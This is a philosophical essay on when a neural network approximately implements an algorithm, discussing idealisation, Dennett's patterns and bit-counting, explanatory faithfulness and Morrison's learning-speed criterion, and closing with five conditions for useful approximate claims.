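Another possible reason is that something pulls the network towards the simple algorithm. If a larger system treats the answer on stars and moons as an error and corrects it, the amended algorithm describes only a temporary stage. We can test this by training the network further and seeing whether the exception disappears. Something similar happened in the modular addition networks, where training gradually removed the memorised answers and left the trigonometric procedure. But training rewards good outputs, and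 several algorithms may produce them. The small sorting networks, for example, learned two different solutions to the same task. The pull also stops when training ends. The weights of GPT-2 small are fixed, so the object's influence on its choice of name is as much a part of the model as the three steps are.

The simpler algorithm may also predict better. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that people looking for a short description of a task and networks learning to generalise may rely on similar principles. They cite evidence that both learn in ways consistent with compression. In the star-and-moon case, however, the amended algorithm's extra clause only records one observation, so the two algorithms make identical predictions about every other pair of shapes.

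A more general clause could make a prediction that researchers can check. If Q were also 1 whenever both shapes had sharp points, for example, the algorithm would predict that the network confuses triangles with squares. Extra detail of this kind can be worth including, just as the omitted heads were worth including to explain GPT-2 small's errors. It is reasonable to choose the simpler of two accounts that predict equally well, but we have to compare their predictions first.

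The most convincing reason is that people usually want to explain more than a fixed list of answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what we could want beyond exact implementation if we cared only about one network's behaviour on one list of inputs at one time. In practice, researchers see a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to know how it will behave on other inputs and after further training. They also often have only a vague idea of what belongs to the task.

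A child who can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces may have learned to compare relations in general. If so, and if the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows. If the child fails, we conclude that Q stood for sameness only within a limited range of objects. An exact record of the child's answers about shapes and faces would give us no reason to expect either success or failure with arrows.

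Geiger and colleagues define implementation so permissively that nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. They conclude that implementation alone does not guarantee a good explanation. We can predict new behaviour only if the network also sorts new inputs into the same internal categories, which depends on how it works and how it learned. They suspect that the right restrictions on mappings will differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

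### Approximation and idealisation

Scientists have long relied on descriptions they know to be inexact. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties serve as an inexact description of the first.

Norton's example is an object falling through a medium that resists it slightly. Starting from rest, its speed after t seconds is

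v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. Early in the fall, v = gt is a good approximation. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, it gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, when the true speed is 9.33. After ten seconds it gives 98, when the true speed is 62. The next term in the series, gkt²/2, warns us about the error. It is 0.49 after one second, close to the actual error of 0.47.

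We can turn this approximation into an idealisation by imagining the same object falling in a vacuum, where v = gt is exactly true. But such a step can fail. If we stretch a sphere of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinitely long shape is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder is therefore a poor idealisation of long ellipsoids, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of their ratio.

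The hand-built network for the two-pairs task has the same problem. Its errors on fractional inputs become rarer as its parameter ε shrinks towards zero, but the network isn't perfect at ε = 0, because it then always outputs "yes".

A claim that a network approximately implements an algorithm could be an approximation or an idealisation. An approximation describes the network's own activations and outputs, with some error. An idealisation describes an imaginary network that runs the algorithm perfectly, and people may then assume that the real network shares the imaginary one's other properties. An imaginary network that followed the three-step procedure would have no answer when both names occur twice, but GPT-2 small usually has one. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not if we want to know how it floats.

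Which inaccuracies matter therefore depends on the question. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, the philosopher Potochnik uses "idealisation" more broadly, for any assumption scientists make without regard for whether it is true. In her account, such assumptions help people grasp causal patterns, which are regularities that hold within a limited scope and may have exceptions. The ideal gas law is one such pattern. It ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, and it breaks down at low temperatures and high pressures, but it still shows how heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure.

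Potochnik judges an assumption by its role in the account and by the account's purpose. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, which removes the effect of chance on which traits spread. That is acceptable for explaining the role of natural selection, but not the role of chance. Similarly, we can leave the object out of the three-step procedure when explaining how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, but the object may be the reason it sometimes chooses the wrong one.

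In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, Currie (2018) objects that Potochnik underestimates explanations of highly particular cases. This matters for neural networks because people often want to explain a single failure, such as one harmful answer, and a pattern that holds on most other inputs is of little use for that.

### Counting what an approximation saves

Dennett offers a way to quantify the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. His example is a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, that form five black bars. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots don't fit the bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has found that description.

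We can do the same for a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 pairs and 199 possible answers, from 0 to 198. Specifying one of 199 answers takes log₂(199), or about 7.64 bits, so a table of everything the network outputs needs about 76,400 bits. Suppose a short addition algorithm matches the network on all but 100 pairs. For each exception, we need 13.29 bits to specify which of the 10,000 pairs it is and 7.64 bits to give the network's answer. That is 20.93 bits per exception, so the full description takes about 2,100 bits plus the length of the algorithm.

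The saving disappears at about 3,600 exceptions, depending on the algorithm's length. This limit comes from listing each exception's position, which is inefficient. We could instead mark each of the 10,000 pairs, in order, with one bit that records whether the algorithm is right. The table compares the two methods, leaving out the algorithm's length.

| Exceptions | Bits if we list positions | Bits if we mark every pair |
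|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,100 | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 20,900 | 17,600 |
| 3,600 | 75,300 | 37,500 |
| 8,700 | 182,100 | 76,400 |

With marks, the saving lasts until there are about 8,700 exceptions. With the best possible code for randomly scattered errors, an algorithm of negligible length would save something as long as it was right more often than a random guess. Dennett's picture also needs a better code than a list of positions. With a quarter of the dots wrong, listing the 225 positions would take about 2,200 bits, compared with 900 for the original picture and about 730 for an ideal code.

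Saving some bits is therefore a very low standard, which an addition algorithm could meet even if it disagreed with the network on 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Counting bits is more useful for comparing two algorithms, especially when the exceptions have a pattern. A network that never carried would be wrong on 4,500 pairs, and listing these exceptions would take about 94,200 bits. Adding one clause to the algorithm, "subtract 10 if the last digits add up to ten or more", replaces the whole list, so the amended algorithm is clearly the better account.

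The example of the star and the moon is different because it has only one exception. Writing that exception into the algorithm takes about as many bits as listing it separately. We therefore can't use the bit count to decide whether to call it part of the algorithm or an error, and the choice depends on what we want to do with the description. Dennett notes that people sometimes want every exception, sometimes only the error rate, and sometimes neither.

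Dennett illustrates this with two people who bet on what comes next in a noisy sequence. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better by placing more bets in the same time. Dennett adds that two such patterns can disagree about an important case without either being better overall. Researchers studying a network have an advantage in such cases because they can intervene on it to look for evidence that its outputs don't provide.

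Counting exceptions in a network's outputs can't tell us how it adds, because adding by carrying and adding by remainders give the same answers and so leave the same exceptions. One remedy is to count exceptions in the results of interventions instead. If we copy one variable, such as the carry, between every ordered pair of the 10,000 inputs, there are 100 million results. A table of them takes roughly 764 million bits, and each exception takes about 34 bits to list. Listing exceptions this way is inefficient, and it no longer saves bits over the table once interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls below about 78%.

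Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also divide the length of a description into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections it needs. They look for the simplest explanation whose error is within a set limit, rather than the one that minimises the total length. They apply the limit to each part of the network that the explanation covers, so that accurate final answers can't make up for errors inside the network. Even then, a short description may not help a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original file.

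### What an approximate account can hide

A process can produce a visible pattern without following that pattern. Dennett shows two sets of striped pictures. For one set, a program drew perfect bars and then added random errors. For the other, a program scattered dots more densely around certain points and sharpened the result by repeated local votes. Dennett says it can be reasonable to describe both as bars and ignore the difference. That description is enough for someone who only wants to predict the next dot, but a researcher who says a network implements an algorithm is making a claim about the process. A bag of heuristics can produce nearly the same answers as an algorithm, just as the second program produced something like bars.

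The location of errors can help tell competing explanations apart, so a description that gives only the error rate leaves out useful evidence. In the pictures made by voting, the edges of the bars are more often slightly out of place, whereas random errors can fall anywhere. Similarly, a network with separate rules for different ranges of numbers might make most of its mistakes near the boundaries between ranges.

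Kowalska and Kwaśnicka consider distinguishing explanations that reflect a network's computation from stories that people impose on it a central difficulty of the field. Some critics think the problem has no solution. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and that the task is to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

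An exact description isn't always an explanation. One can write a whole language model as a single enormous formula, but Millière and Buckner consider such a formula useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires an explanation's steps to closely match the network's activations. The explanation can be approximate, but it must approximate what they call the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's own computations over its learned representations. If the network has memorised its answers or relies on faulty heuristics, its ur-explanation may not be very interesting. A short, elegant algorithm would then be misleading, however well it predicted the answers.

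Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has only one ur-explanation. This doesn't identify a unique high-level algorithm, because two algorithms perfectly fit the small "exclusive or" network in many different places. Their definition also doesn't specify how to compare an algorithm's variable with a long list of activations, so researchers still have to choose a mapping and a measure of closeness.

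Another objection is that the word "approximate" wrongly suggests that exact abstraction is the normal case. Nearly every abstraction people use is leaky, meaning that the details it leaves out sometimes affect the result. A programmer can usually ignore how a sorting function works, but not when a list is too long for the computer's memory. On this view, a theory that requires every step to match covers few cases of interest, and a theory of abstraction should mainly be about the problems that leaks cause. Sun and Toneva similarly object that the strict equivalence in causal abstraction makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about.

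Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues already score inexact matches between an algorithm and a network, but these scores don't determine how mismatches in separate steps combine. Suppose an algorithm has five steps, and each matches the network on 95% of inputs. If the mismatches all occur on the same inputs, the whole algorithm matches on 95%. If they occur independently, it matches on about 77%, and if they never overlap, on 75%. The five steps have the same separate scores in all three cases. This is one objection to the view that the exact theory is a starting point and most of it will carry over to approximate claims.

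### Judging implementation by learning speed

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) rejects the search for matching parts altogether, because researchers have found such parts in only a few networks. Morrison proposes judging which algorithm a network implements by how quickly the network learns related tasks. In Morrison's example, a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 could either double the number and add 2, or add 1 and double the result. Because 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are always equal, no test of outputs can distinguish the two algorithms.

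The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equivalent, but they differ in how much has to change when the network learns a new function. To learn 4x + 2, a network that uses 2x + 2 has to change one number, while a network that uses 2(x + 1) has to change two, because its formula becomes 4(x + ½). To learn 4x + 4, the first network has to change two numbers and the second has to change one. A network that had memorised the four answers would have to change all of them in both cases, so it shouldn't learn either function faster than the other.

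Morrison trained two small networks with different starting weights on 2x + 2, then trained each further on six related functions. One was faster at learning 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12, and the other at learning 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2. Morrison concludes that the first network doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse holds for the second.

The proposal suits the goal of predicting how a network will behave after further training. It also implies that the algorithm depends on the training method and data, which Morrison accepts. The same weights could therefore implement different algorithms under different training methods.

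The learning speeds may reflect differences in the networks' parts. The last step in such a network is usually a weighted sum plus a constant. Two networks can both compute 2x + 2, one with a sum of 2x and a constant of 2, the other with a sum of 2x + 2 and a constant of 0. Doubling the weights but not the constant gives 4x + 2 in the first network and 4x + 4 in the second. A researcher might have predicted the difference in speed from the last layer. Learning speed seems more useful as extra evidence about a network than as the definition of what it implements.

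### Conditions for a useful approximate claim

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as a search for approximate abstractions that are faithful enough for genuine explanation. The arguments above suggest five conditions an abstraction must meet to be faithful enough.

An approximate claim should have a stated domain, just as we restrict v = gt to the early part of a fall. "GPT-2 small outputs the name that occurs only once" is a reasonable claim about sentences in which exactly one name is repeated. Ideally, people can tell whether an input belongs to the domain without running the network, which they can't do if the domain is just a list of inputs on which the algorithm happened to work.

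Researchers should say where the errors fall within the domain a claim covers. If an addition algorithm disagrees with a network on 100 of 10,000 pairs, the errors might be scattered, so that any pair has about a 1% chance of being wrong. They might also be the 100 pairs whose first number is 99, in which case the algorithm always fails on those pairs and matches the network on the rest. It also helps to know which step fails, because an error in computing a variable and an error in using it need different repairs.

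The mapping between network and algorithm should be no more complex than the algorithm. Millhouse (2021) defends a similar condition for patterns in general: if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret the system as having it. We can't apply this too literally to neural networks. A linear map that reads one variable from 512 neurons has 512 weights, which at 8 bits each take up 4,096 bits, more than a short addition program. A more sensible requirement is that the mapping doesn't perform any of the steps we attribute to the network. For example, if the algorithm compares two objects and the mapping has to do the comparison, we have no evidence that the network does it.

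The algorithm should also do better than an equally simple rival. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. Researchers therefore need inputs or interventions for which the rivals make different predictions, like those that distinguished the price-checking algorithms in Alpaca. A rival can also be trivial, such as a program that always gives the most common answer.

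Finally, the claim should hold on inputs other than those used to fit it. A flexible mapping can memorise the results of interventions, and an amended algorithm can include the exceptions that researchers have already seen. For a fair test, researchers should fix the algorithm, the mapping and the domain before seeing the new results. They should also include inputs on which the network is likely to fail, since many accounts make the same predictions on easy inputs.

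The Pizza account of modular addition comes close to meeting all five. It covers every pair of numbers below 59, its formula identifies the difficult pairs, it uses a simple mapping onto circles, and it fitted its network better than the Clock did. Researchers can run every possible input, so there are no new ones left to test. But removing all but one circle put the network in a situation it had never been in, and the formula still predicted where the network would fail.
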